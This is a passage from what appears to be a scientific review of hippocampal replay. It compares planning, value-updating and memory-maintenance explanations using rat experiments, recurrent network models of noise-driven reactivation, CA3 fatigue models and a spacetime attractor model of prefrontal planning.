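Recordings could distinguish the two mechanisms. A change of hidden state should appear in prefrontal activity during the same pause, whereas a change of stored value should appear as a lasting change in value signals for the replayed place. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, provide some evidence for delayed effects in people, using brain imaging to link replay during rest to later success in revising plans. In animals, *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) suggests that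 joint replay in the hippocampus and striatum reinforces values already learned, while replay within the striatum updates them. According to the paper, though, the joint replay may simply favour the paths the animal takes most often or is most likely to take next.

### A rule the brain could follow

An animal could rank its memories by gain only if it knew, before making each revision, how that revision would change its policy. Mattar and Daw acknowledge that this is unrealistic and offer the theory as an account of which replays would be most useful, without a mechanism for finding them. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, explain that a brain would need to try out a change for every stored memory and keep the result without altering the connections it was testing.

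Their alternative picks the next memory $e$ at random, with a preference for those that score highly on

$$R(e \mid e_t) = C(e)\,D(e \mid e_t)\,[1 - I(e)],$$

where $e_t$ is the memory just replayed. $C$ is the strength of the memory, which grows with repetition and reward. $D$ is its closeness to $e_t$, measured along paths the animal could walk, so that two places on opposite sides of a wall are far apart. $I$ temporarily blocks memories that have just had their turn, which pushes the sequence onward. Nothing in the formula refers to a goal or a coming choice, yet the replays go around barriers.

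These replays also help the agent learn. On a track, in an open field and in a maze, simulated agents with this rule learned almost as fast as agents with Mattar and Daw's, if they used a setting that favours memories leading up to the one just replayed. That setting produces mostly reverse sequences. Another setting favours memories that start nearby. It better matches the recorded pattern of forward replay before a run and reverse replay after it, but agents using it learned only slightly faster than with random replay. Diekmann and Cheng therefore let the agent switch between the two, using the first setting more after surprises. The switch seems reasonable, but in this model the replays that look most like a rat's planning contribute least to learning.

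Some evidence supports the randomness. After rats foraged in an open arena without a fixed goal, their replays resembled a random walk, although the rats' own movements had not. The distance covered in a random walk grows with time to the power 0.5. The power was between 0.45 and 0.53 for the recorded replays, and between 0.47 and 0.57 for the model's replays over a wide range of parameters.

### Rats that replay yesterday's goals

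The most direct challenge to the planning view comes from Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*. They argued that earlier tasks had used a few fixed reward sites, which made it hard to tell whether a rat was replaying its destination or a place where it had often eaten. They built a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. The rat began each trial at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. Small rewards during the long pauses before the choice were meant to encourage replay. Once the rat found the goal arm, it could return for 4 to 15 rewards before the goal moved without warning, which happened several times in a session.

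The team recorded from four well-trained rats and used a decoder that found a continuous path or place in about 95% of sharp-wave ripples. Between 35% and 47% of the ripples, depending on the rat, depicted a part of the maze the rat was not in. The team wanted to know which arms these remote replays depicted before the choice.

While the rats were searching, about 20% of the remote replays depicted the previous goal, against 12.5% expected by chance. In a regression covering all search trials, the increase for that arm was about twofold. The rats replayed the arm they were about to enter only slightly more than expected, and not every rat did so. They replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance. Once they were reliably returning to the new goal, the pattern was nearly the same, and the previous goal was still the most replayed arm relative to chance.

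Replay of the current goal increased slowly and was reliably above baseline only after the rat had collected at least five rewards there. After the goal moved, the rats abandoned the old arm within a few trials, but they kept replaying it more than other arms through at least two further goals. Among arms that had never held the reward in that session, the rats more often replayed those they had not entered for more than five trials.

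Gillespie and colleagues then looked for any effect of replay on individual choices:

- Rats replayed the arm they were about to enter less than once per trial on average.
- When they went to a wrong arm despite knowing the goal, they had not replayed the goal any less. One rat had replayed it more.
- A statistical model that received the number of replays of each relevant arm could barely do better than chance at telling correct trials from errors.
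- Replaying the previous goal made a visit there neither more nor less likely.

The last result is relevant to the recurrent model, whose agent turns away from a path after a simulation of it fails to reach the goal. The result isn't decisive, because rats that already knew the new goal seldom visited the old one, so a replay could hardly have reduced those visits further. The results on errors don't have this limitation.

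Gillespie and colleagues also doubt that these replays update values. The rats changed their behaviour much faster than their replays changed, so the replays can hardly have driven the change. The task design adds to this doubt. The program did not reuse a goal until all eight arms had served as goals, which rarely happened in one session, so an old goal would almost never be rewarded again in that session and its need should have been low. They propose instead that replay maintains the representation of places that have been important or that the animal is at risk of forgetting, and that some other process, perhaps theta sequences, uses these representations to make choices. Evidence from people is consistent with this. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information and predicts memory performance*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) had participants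 study 15 objects and found that during the rest that followed, the hippocampus replayed the less well remembered objects more.

Proponents of this view reinterpret Pfeiffer and Foster's home-well result. Home was where the rat had eaten most often, so replays would favour it whether or not the rat was about to go there. Replays may also match the coming path better than the past one because the hippocampus avoids replaying the path just taken, rather than because it selects the coming one. The same reasoning could explain part of the match between successful replays and the next step in Jensen and colleagues' rat data, since home was both the best-rewarded well and the next destination.

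### Hungry rats that replay the way to water

To support this view, Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Carey and colleagues, in which four rats ran a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The experimenters withheld food on some days and water on others. Hungry rats mostly chose food and thirsty rats mostly chose water, but their replays shifted toward the other arm. In 13 of 15 changes from one session to the next, replay during the rest before the task shifted in the opposite direction from behaviour.

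This fits poorly with the simplest form of the value theory, because need is highest along the path the animal expects to take. A planner might simulate the rejected option to decide against it, but it would presumably simulate the chosen option too, and it has no obvious reason to start before the day's task. The evidence is less clear for forward sequences, which matter most to planning. Their shift was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

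Gillespie and colleagues explain the result by describing the neglected arm as a rewarded place the rat hasn't visited lately. This explanation fits replays after a session better than replays before one. A rat that is hungry today was thirsty in the previous session and mostly ran to water, so it has neglected food, yet its replays before today's session favoured water. Carey and colleagues concluded that the motivational state itself influences replay, but neither memory upkeep nor planning explains why it would shift replay away from what the rat currently needs.

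### Replay from memory and context

Gillespie and colleagues describe what replay is for without modelling how it selects its content. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro model that selection in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, adapting theories of how people recall lists of words. As an animal moves, the model links each place to a slowly changing context, a weighted mixture of recent experiences. If the animal runs from A to B to C, the context at B still contains traces of A, and the context at C contains traces of both. During rest, one place becomes active and retrieves its context, the context retrieves another place, and the process repeats until it stops by chance or strays to something irrelevant. Neighbouring places share much of their context, so the replay usually follows an orderly path.

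The model reproduces many of the findings used as evidence for value learning, even though it doesn't calculate values. A rat resting at the start of a track can only retrieve what comes after, so its replays run forward, and at the end they run backward. Larger rewards make the model link the rewarded place to its context more strongly, and in simulations this increased backward replay but not forward replay. The reward asymmetry is therefore consistent with both accounts. With one set of parameters, the model also produced shortcuts, remote replay and replay of the arm the animal had used less, as in the T-maze.

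That last result depends on a mechanism that makes recently active memories less likely to start a replay. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer called this a major caveat and found it hard to see how the brain would apply such suppression just before sleep. Zhou and colleagues reply that the brain could tag memories by how active they had been, and point to recent evidence that neurons that have fired a lot become temporarily less excitable. Like the appeal to neglected places, the mechanism is hard to reconcile with the T-maze result. It should suppress replay of the arm the rats preferred in the previous session, but they replayed that arm before the next session. The reviewer also thought the result about direction was nearly trivial, since nothing follows the last place on a track, and doubted that it would hold if the animal rested elsewhere.

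In Zhou and colleagues' view, replay serves to strengthen and reorganise memories, and the benefits for behaviour need not be immediate. They accept that a decision system could sometimes read out a replay and use it for planning.

### Two reviews that favour later benefits

*Awake replay* (van der Meer and Bendor, 2025) reviews the evidence that replay in waking rodents supports decisions as they happen, and finds it marginal. Van der Meer had also worked on the hunger and thirst experiment. The review proposes two other functions. Replay may let the brain learn from imagined experience for later use, much as in Mattar and Daw's theory, and it may tag memories so that they are strengthened first during sleep. In both cases the important changes take place outside the hippocampus.

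Where replay occurs supports doubts that it guides the next choice. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between a safe arm and one with a shock, but nearly all their replays occurred at the main reward site between trials. Only two of the four rats had any replays just before the choice. One of these rats twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then one up the safe arm. This looks like deliberation, but the rat had no choice on those trials.

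Mattar, one of the recurrent network model's creators, has moved toward the view that simulation mainly serves learning, so he apparently doesn't regard the model as a complete account of replay. The blog Neurobriefs summarises his 2026 review with Daw, *Planning in the brain: it's not what you think it is* (not the older review with almost the same title). According to the summary, they argue that replay largely trains other brain circuits ahead of time, and that simulating options just before choosing is one of a wider family of processes and perhaps not the most common. The medical education site Omnicuris describes the review in similar terms. The blog also lists the recurrent network model as evidence that training over many tasks shapes how the prefrontal cortex plans.

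### How the planning side can reply

Replay may serve memory at some times and planning at others, so evidence that some replay serves memory doesn't rule out a role in planning. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, found that replays just before a rat set off toward a reward, or just after it arrived, favoured the current path, while replays during long pauses did not. An analysis that pools all pauses could miss such a signal. In humans, Wimmer and colleagues also found that replay before a choice differed from replay after its outcome. However, Gillespie and colleagues checked the last replay before each choice separately and still found no link to what the rat did.

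Task demands may matter more. In Gillespie's eight-arm maze, a rat only had to remember which arm gave reward, and every arm was close to the centre, whereas the walls in Widloski and Foster's arena changed between sessions and the rat had to find a way around them. Jensen and colleagues' agent often moved without a rollout when the goal was near, and a practised rat choosing a known arm has similarly little to gain from simulation. The absence of planning in Gillespie's task is therefore unsurprising, but this explanation implies that the many replays recorded there had some other purpose.

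Another possibility is that the brain acts on only some replays. In a 2019 experiment by Shin, Tang and colleagues, hippocampal replay alone did not predict which way a rat would turn, but the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex were more closely coordinated during replays of the path it then took. This is roughly where Jensen and colleagues' theory would predict an effect. Gillespie and colleagues note that the coordination appeared only after the rats had mastered the task, when replay was rare, and suspect that the coordination accompanies good performance without causing it.

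### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | If replay guides the next choice | If replay updates stored values | If replay maintains memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places replayed before a choice | Options for that choice | Places the animal expects to visit and where it could choose better | Places with many past rewards, and places not visited lately |
| Replay after the goal moves | Changes once the animal knows the new goal | Changes as values and expected visits change | Lags behind behaviour |
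| Effect of a single replay | Next choice depends on whether the replayed path succeeds | Choices change at the replayed place, perhaps much later | No particular choice has to change |
| Signal outside the hippocampus | Prefrontal activity shifts during the same pause | Value signals for the replayed place change and stay changed | Connections that represent the place become stronger |

The first trials after a rat discovers a new goal are especially informative, because the rat knows where to go but has hardly been rewarded there. In Gillespie's maze, replay of the goal lagged behind the rat's knowledge of it, as the memory account predicts. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, replays matched the path the rat was about to take even in the first 19 trials of the day, but a rat might already have had several rewards at the home well during those trials.

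The ambiguity disappears when the animal has never been rewarded at the goal. In a 2015 experiment by Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues, rats saw food in one of two arms they could not enter. During later rest, hippocampal sequences depicted the arm with the food more than the other. Gillespie and colleagues count a place the animal has never visited as the extreme case of one it hasn't visited recently, but the rats had visited neither arm, so this can't explain the preference. The sequences came well before the rats could enter either arm, which fits preparation for a later choice better than planning the next move or maintaining old memories.

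## The view that replay-like sequences arise without planning

A recurrent network trained only to track its position can produce replay-like sequences when its input stops. This differs from explanations based on planning, value learning or memory upkeep, which all attribute replay to some benefit to the animal. The connections that keep the network's position estimate accurate during movement still shape its activity at rest, and internal noise moves the position it represents from place to place. Researchers call this noise-driven reactivation. Jensen and colleagues designed their agent's rollouts as paths through space, whereas these sequences arise without anyone designing them or training the network to produce them.

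### How correcting noise turns into replay

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Conditions for Offline Reactivation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when replay-like sequences should arise without planning. Their network performs path integration, keeping track of position by adding up movements. At each time step it receives the animal's velocity but not its position, and random noise disturbs its units. It is trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells scattered over a two-dimensional arena. The researchers supplied these place cells, so their presence is not a finding.

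Let $s$ be the animal's position, $f(s)$ the place-cell activity at that position, and $r$ the activity of the network's units. A matrix $D$ converts $r$ into the output. Krishna and colleagues took the expected error one step ahead and replaced it with an upper bound that has two parts. One part is small if the network shifts its estimate by the right amount, and the other is small if it cancels the noise from the previous step. Minimising each part separately gives the best update during movement:

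$$\Delta r = \Big[\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log p(r) \;+\; D^{\dagger}\,\frac{df}{ds}\,\frac{ds}{dt}\Big]\Delta t \;+\; \sigma\,\eta$$

The second term in the brackets is the tracking term. It uses $D^{\dagger}$, which reverses $D$, to convert the change in place-cell activity required by the velocity $ds/dt$ into a change in the units. The last term is noise with strength $\sigma$, where $\eta$ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance $\Delta t$, the length of the time step.

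The first term corrects for the noise. Here $p(r)$ is the probability of finding the network in state $r$ during waking activity, and the slope of its logarithm, known as the score, points toward more common states. The network has no direct measure of the noise. But if it is in a rare state, noise is more likely to have pushed it there from a more common state than from a rarer one, so the best correction is a small move back toward the common states.

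When the animal rests, the velocity is zero and the tracking term disappears. Krishna and colleagues also assume that the variance of the noise doubles, which multiplies its strength by $\sqrt{2}$:

$$\Delta r = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log p(r)\,\Delta t \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\eta$$

This is the formula for Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution using only the slope of its logarithm. The noise moves the network between states, the correction pulls it back toward common ones, and over time the network visits each state as often as it did during waking.

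As an invented one-dimensional example, let $r$ be the network's estimate of its position on a track, in centimetres from the middle. During waking, $r$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 50, so its variance is 2,500 and the score is $-r/2500$. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\Delta t = 1$, the correction is $-100\,r/2500 = -0.04\,r$. Each step therefore moves the estimate 4% of the way back to the middle and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

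1. The estimate is at 50 when the input stops. The correction is −2. If the noise happens to be +12, the estimate moves to 60.
2. The correction is now −2.4. With noise of −20, the estimate moves to 37.6.
3. The correction is −1.5. With noise of −9, the estimate moves to 27.1.

A decoder would show a path that wanders along the track while the animal sits still. Over many steps, the positions would have a standard deviation of about 50, as during waking. If the noise stayed at its waking level, the standard deviation would be about 36 and the path would stay closer to the middle. Doubling the noise therefore affects how closely replay matches waking activity, but not whether replay occurs.

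The mathematics covers an idealised network. It optimises one step at a time, assuming that all earlier steps went well, and minimises the upper bound on the error instead of the error itself. It also assumes that the animal's habits don't change, so $p(r)$ is the same at every moment. Real networks might not learn this solution, so the team also trained some.

### What the trained networks did at rest

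Without input, the trained networks produced smooth paths that covered most of the arena, though less evenly than the waking paths. In a more demanding test, Krishna and colleagues trained other networks on an animal that mostly ran in a ring around the centre of the arena. At rest, these networks produced paths in the ring. The result held with and without the extra noise, and also for networks of gated recurrent units, which Jensen and colleagues' agent uses.

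Noise mattered less than the theory implies. Networks that had no noise during training or at rest still visited roughly the right places, probably because training had made the familiar states attractive anyway, but each path explored less of the arena. Adding noise at rest to networks trained without it didn't help, because their decoded positions then jumped erratically. Only networks trained with noise produced paths that were both smooth and varied.

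The theory predicts how often the network visits each state at rest, but not the order of the visits. To examine order, Krishna and colleagues trained a network to track the direction of a head that mostly turned counter-clockwise. At rest, the network's sequences also tended to run counter-clockwise, but less clearly, and they sometimes reversed. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why any of the order survived. They suggest using this partial loss of order to test the theory in the brain, because a network trained explicitly to generate realistic experience would also have to reproduce the order.

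### Predicting the next observation

Krishna and colleagues trained their networks to produce specified place-cell activity. In *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, Levenstein and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to predict upcoming sensory input. These networks develop cells tuned to particular places even though their training targets contain no place-cell activity.

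They also hid most of the input during training, so the network received it only every few steps and had to maintain its estimate between inputs. This made the network's internal map more like the layout of the environment. It also made later replay more coherent, as expected, because the network had practised running without input for several steps and was better prepared to do so for longer.

According to a summary from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, the sequences the network produced at rest statistically resembled its waking activity and replayed recently visited locations. The researchers could steer these sequences by feeding the network a virtual head-direction signal. This matters for the debate about planning because a network that continues a path in whatever direction it is given already does most of what a world model does. Jensen and colleagues' agent produces its rollouts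 in much the same way.

### Paths that lead somewhere, and faster

The assumption that $p(r)$ stays the same doesn't hold for an animal running to a goal. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) therefore studied runs that start in one place and drift toward another. Suppose the average run starts at 0 and approaches a goal at 100 centimetres, covering 63% of the remaining distance every second. The average position is 63 centimetres after one second and 86 after two. An estimate of 63 is common one second into the run but rare at the start, so the right correction depends on how much time has passed, which can't be determined from the current estimate alone.

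For bell-curve distributions like these, the correction is always a pull toward the average in proportion to the distance from it, although the average and the strength of the pull change over time. The team therefore built leakage into the network, so that each unit keeps a fixed fraction of its previous activity. Networks with leakage learned to track position better, especially when training hid more of the input. The comparison measured tracking, so it supports the idea that leakage helps learning but doesn't show that brains need it to produce replay.

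The same paper and its successor, *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026), address two other shortcomings of the basic network. Its replay tends to reach a familiar endpoint and stay there, and is no faster than waking activity.

Levenstein and colleagues had addressed the first problem with adaptation, in which neurons that have been active for a while respond less. In a network, this slow negative feedback pushes activity out of any state it has occupied for long. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues tested adaptation in a T-shaped maze and a triangle, where each waking run went from one endpoint to another and stopped. With adaptation, replays often continued to a third endpoint or returned to an earlier one, a sequence that had never occurred during waking. But adaptation also slowed most replays,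 because it opposed the pull of the place they were approaching. It did not slow them in a simulated rat whose paths all led to the same central area.

To speed replay up, the team added momentum. At each step the network keeps part of its previous change and adds the new one:

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} + d, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}}$$

Here $d$ is the change the network would make without momentum, $v$ is the change it actually makes, and $\lambda$ is a friction between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ there is no momentum. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d$ stays at 1 centimetre per step. The network moves 1 centimetre, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2 centimetres per step. In practice the speedup is smaller, because $d$ shrinks as the replay nears its endpoint.

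In the three tasks with defined endpoints, replays with momentum reached the endpoints in up to 30% less time than waking runs. Combined with adaptation, momentum also made replays visit more endpoints on average. This is one of the first demonstrations that a trained network of this type can replay sequences faster than they occurred in waking runs. But 30% less time means only about 1.4 times the speed, while Ólafsdóttir and colleagues put rat replay at about twenty times running speed. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that published estimates range from 1–2 times to 8–20 times, depending on the assumptions of the analysis, but their model fits only the lowest of these estimates.

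Adaptation and momentum each also generally made the whole set of replayed paths less like the whole set of waking paths, though momentum undid some of the distortion from adaptation. With these mechanisms, the original theory's main result, that replay samples faithfully from waking activity, no longer fully holds.

Whether neurons implement momentum is unknown. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues show that a neuron could approximate it by responding to recent changes in its input as well as to the input itself, for example by subtracting a delayed copy that arrives on another branch. They suggest that chemicals such as acetylcholine, which are scarcer in sleep, switch this mechanism on and off. If so, raising their levels at rest should make replay much slower.

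### Connections and fatigue in CA3

Other models start from the anatomy of the hippocampus. Most concern CA3, a region whose excitatory cells have many connections to one another. *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation*, which presents a theory of predictive learning like Levenstein and colleagues', also proposes that CA3 stores sequences.

In *Hippocampal sharp wave-ripples and the associated sequence replay emerge from structured synaptic interactions* (2022), Ecker, Bagi and colleagues simulated 8,000 excitatory and 150 inhibitory cells, with many properties fitted to measurements from brain slices. During simulated runs along a 3-metre track, the connection between two cells grew stronger whenever they fired close together in time, in either order, so cells for neighbouring places became strongly connected in both directions. The researchers then stopped the learning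 and gave the cells only random input.

The network alternated between quiet periods and bursts with ripple oscillations, and in most bursts activity travelled forward or backward along the track. Neighbouring cells excite one another and the inhibitory cells suppress the rest, so activity gathers in a small group that represents one place. These cells soon tire, and the activity moves to neighbours that haven't fired yet. It keeps going in the same direction because the cells behind it are still tired.

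Ecker and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing one component at a time. When they removed fatigue, the activity stayed in one place. When they shuffled the connections but kept their strengths, replay disappeared. When they used a learning rule that depends on which cell fires first, replay ran only forward.

Stimulating 100 cells with neighbouring place fields for 200 milliseconds also made replay start at that place. This may explain why many replays start at the animal's own position, as local forward replays do by definition. A rat's surroundings could stimulate its cells in the same way, so that replay runs forward from the start of a track and backward from the end without any plan.

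Fatigue can also explain some of the variety of replay. In *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a simpler network produced replays that stayed still, drifted like a random walk or jumped to distant places, depending on how strong and how noisy the fatigue was. The model also links stronger fatigue to longer theta sweeps. Consistent with this, longer sweeps accompanied more wide-ranging replay in rat recordings.

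Replay can also arise without fatigue. *Forward and reverse delay-driven hippocampal replay without symmetric plasticity* (2026) describes a network that replays in both directions because signals take time to travel between its cells. Its connections do not need to be equal in both directions. A model that reproduces replay therefore shows that a mechanism is sufficient, but recordings are needed to determine whether rats use it.

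### Tired cells and the order of replays

Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found signs of neural fatigue in rats. For about three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just run. Successive replays also avoided repeating one another, over a shorter period. A network model with fatigue reproduced both effects. The review *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* describes an older idea that recently active cells stay more excitable and are more likely to start a replay, which predicts the opposite of the early avoidance.

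The 2024 preprint *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay* reports that early replays mostly showed the path the rat was about to take, as if the rat were planning it. But when that path overlapped with the past one, early replays avoided both. This is hard for the planning view to explain, because if the rat needed to replay its route to choose it, the overlap shouldn't matter. Some of the match between early replays and the coming path may arise because the past path is temporarily unavailable for replay.

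Later in the stop, the past path came to dominate, which fatigue alone can't explain. Mallory and colleagues used light to disturb activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, and found that the late phase depended on this input. So even in this account, replay depends on more than the connections and fatigue of cells in the hippocampus.

These results bear on Jensen and colleagues' finding that replays of the home well became more common from one replay to the next. They interpret this as a policy that improves with each simulation. A rat waiting at a random well had just come from home, so the way back probably overlapped with the path it had just run. Fatigue should suppress replays of that path at first, and they should become more common as the fatigue wears off.

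Suppose a rested rat replays the way home three times as often as the way to any other well, only because it has run there most. Just after it arrives from home, fatigue cancels this advantage, so in the first replay the way home is as likely as any other. In the second replay it is twice as likely, and in the third it is three times as likely. The over-representation of home therefore grows across replays, even though no replay has improved anything.

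The control condition also fits this explanation. Before trips to a random well, the rat is at home, and the fatigued path leads to the well it came from, which is usually not the next goal. Fatigue therefore predicts no rise for the next goal, and Jensen and colleagues found none. They removed the linear effect of time since arrival, which should take out some of the recovery from fatigue. But recovery is typically fast at first and slower later, so a linear correction would leave some of it in the data.

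Avoidance between successive replays can instead lower the share that go home. Suppose 40% of first replays go home and 20% go to each of three other places, and no replay can repeat the one before it. The second replay can go home only if the first went elsewhere, and then does so half the time, so the share going home falls to 30%. This kind of fatigue would hide improvement in the policy rather than create a false appearance of it.

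Comparing replays at the same delay after arrival could separate the two explanations. If each replay improves the policy, replays should lead home more often after two earlier replays than after none. If the path just taken is recovering from fatigue, only the delay should matter. Stops after which the rat went home by a different route would also help, because that route would not be fatigued.

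Fatigue can produce similar order effects in theta sweeps. In the model of *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession*, a long sweep fatigues the cells at its far end, so the next sweep is shorter, and the one after that is long again. The model produces this alternation without evaluating anything, although an observer might mistake it for a search that looks far ahead and then checks something nearer.

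### Walls, goals and the next move

The networks reproduce the continuity of replay well. They also reproduce some of its novelty, since adaptation joins familiar stretches into new sequences. Milstein and colleagues (2023) likewise obtained varied sequences at rest from a CA3 model with adaptation, and noted that real replays can include paths that are possible in the animal's environment but that it has never taken.

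In the basic theory, once a Langevin process of the kind Krishna and colleagues describe has settled, any path is exactly as likely as its reverse. The theory therefore can't by itself explain why forward replay is more common before a run and reverse replay after one. That difference has to come from a particular starting point, fatigue or momentum.

Noise correction should also push activity away from a thick wall, because the animal never enters that region, but it accounts less well for avoidance of thin barriers. The barriers that Widloski and Foster used were thin, and rats visited both sides. In Krishna and colleagues' training target, a place cell's activity depends on straight-line distance, so two points on either side of a thin barrier have almost the same activity, and noise could easily move the position estimate across it. The barriers also moved between sessions, and a network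 with fixed weights would not represent their new positions. In their own simulation, Widloski and Foster had to weaken the connections across each new barrier. Avoiding these barriers therefore requires a quick way to update the map, but it does not require a planner.

The bias toward goals is more direct evidence against the simplest version of this view. If replay samples from waking activity, it should favour the places where the animal has spent the most time, but in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena it favoured the home well instead. The simplest version therefore needs some added influence of reward or intention. Yu and colleagues discuss an influence that does not involve planning at rest. Theta sweeps might strengthen connections along the paths they trace during running, so that later replays follow those paths instead of the rat's actual route. Since the sweeps point toward the goal,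 the replays would too.

None of these networks chooses actions, so none has reproduced the relation between replay and the next action, including Jensen and colleagues' finding that a rat's next step matched successful replays more often than failed ones. A steering signal like Levenstein and colleagues' might reproduce this finding. If a rat has already decided to go home and this decision sets the signal, its replays will tend to lead home and to start in the direction of its next step. The replays would then reflect the decision without contributing to it.

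The same signal would also let a planner use the sequences, by steering one replay to the left and another to the right and comparing where they lead. Noise helps to generate the sequences, but this doesn't rule out planning, since Jensen and colleagues' agent also draws its simulated moves at random. Krishna and colleagues accept that the brain could use reactivation for other computations. To plan with it, the brain would need a further circuit that registers whether a sequence reached the goal and changes the next choice based on the result, as the success flag does for the maze agent.

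## Planning without step-by-step simulation

Some networks can plan without producing sequences. Kristopher Jensen, who was first author on the rollout model, and a new team describe one such network, the spacetime attractor, in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026). The network has a separate group of neurons for each place at each future moment. All the groups are active at once, and they adjust to one another until together they represent a whole route.

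### Neurons for a place at a moment

The theory starts from neural recordings from mice and monkeys that had to carry out a sequence of actions. Different groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex represented different steps of the sequence, and all the groups were active at the same time. In replay, by contrast, place cells represent one position after another.

The activity of an attractor network settles into one of a set of stable patterns. Some animals use such a network to keep track of which way they are facing. Neurons for similar directions excite one another and neurons for different directions inhibit one another, so the network settles on a single direction even if its input is noisy. Jensen and colleagues apply this principle to routes. Each neuron in their model has a preferred place and a delay $\delta$, measured in actions from now. The neuron for place B at $\delta = 2$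 fires when the agent expects to be at B after two actions.

Neurons excite each other if they could belong to the same route. Neurons that represent places at successive moments, one action apart, excite each other if the agent can move directly between those places. Neurons for different places at the same moment inhibit each other, because the agent can't be in both. The connections therefore contain a world model, with a copy of the map between every pair of successive moments.

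The neurons for the present receive the agent's location as input. The neurons for each later moment receive input about the reward that each place will offer at that moment. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for two hours after that, reward input goes to the neurons that represent the restaurant two hours ahead and the cinema four hours ahead.

Let $r_{\delta i}$ be the firing rate of the neuron for place $i$ at delay $\delta$, and $z_{\delta i}$ its logarithm. At each step of the settling process, the network changes $z$ by

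$$\tau\,\Delta z_{\delta i} = -z_{\delta i} + \beta R_{\delta i} + \log\sum_j A_{ij}\,r_{\delta-1,j} + \log\sum_k A_{ki}\,r_{\delta+1,k}$$

and then rescales the rates so that they add up to 1 within each moment. $R_{\delta i}$ is the reward, $\beta$ is how strongly reward counts, and $\tau$ sets how slowly the network changes. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent can move from place $j$ to place $i$ and 0 if it can't. The activity stops changing when

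$$r_{\delta i} \;\propto\; e^{\beta R_{\delta i}}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,r_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\,r_{\delta+1,k}\Big).$$

The first factor favours rewarded places. The second favours places the agent can reach from its planned position at the previous moment, and the third favours places from which it can reach its planned position at the next moment. Because the factors multiply, a place the agent can't reach in time gets no activity, however large its reward.

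### Three places and three moments

Suppose places A, B and C lie in a row, and with each action the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring place. The agent is at A, and there is food at C. The plan covers the present, moment 1 and moment 2. The food doesn't move, so the reward input is the same for both future moments, with a reward factor of 10 at C and 1 elsewhere. At first, each place has a third of the activity at each future moment. The real network changes all its groups gradually and at the same time, but the process is easier to follow one moment at a time.

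1. At moment 1, C drops to zero because the agent can't get there in one move. A and B are both within reach. B can lead to all three places and A to only two, so B gets 60% of the activity and A gets 40%.
2. At moment 2, the agent can reach A or B from either place, but C only from B. The three products are 1 for A, 1 for B and 10 × 0.6 = 6 for C, which gives C 75% of the activity.
3. Back at moment 1, B now has a stronger claim, because most of the activity at moment 2 is at C and only B leads there. B rises to 80%.
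4. At moment 2, C rises to 80% in turn. Further rounds change little, and the network settles at about 84% for B and 81% for C.

The most active neurons now represent the route A, B, C. The network never simulated this route in order, and it changed the middle of the plan after updating the end. The network would settle almost completely with the values that Jensen and colleagues used for navigation, which make the reward factor about 49,000 times as large at the goal as elsewhere.

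The agent reads its next move from the neurons for moment 1 and goes to B. The rest of the plan then shifts forward by one moment, so the agent doesn't have to plan again from scratch. Recordings from mice show a similar shift as the animals work through a sequence.

If two routes are equally good, activity first spreads over both and then settles on one, with noise determining which. When one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it from a neutral start. But when Jensen and colleagues started the network close to the longer route, it stayed there, so the network can settle on a plan that isn't the best.

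### How other models fared

Jensen and colleagues tested the network in four-by-four mazes with plans of up to six actions and compared it with two standard models. Temporal difference learning stores a value for each place and corrects it by trial and error. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place from each starting place, and combines this with current rewards.

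| Task | Temporal difference learning | Successor representation | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stays the same on every trial | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| Goal changes between trials | Fails | Solves it | Solves it |
| Goal moves during a trial | Fails | Fails | Solves it |
| Every place has a new random reward at each moment | Fails | Fails | Solves it |

The last two rows favour the attractor partly because it is the only one of the three with separate neurons for separate moments. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that either of the other two would do better if it also treated the same place at different moments as different states. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence that representing time helps than that settling on a plan helps. It also didn't include a rollout agent.

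### What networks learned from planning tasks

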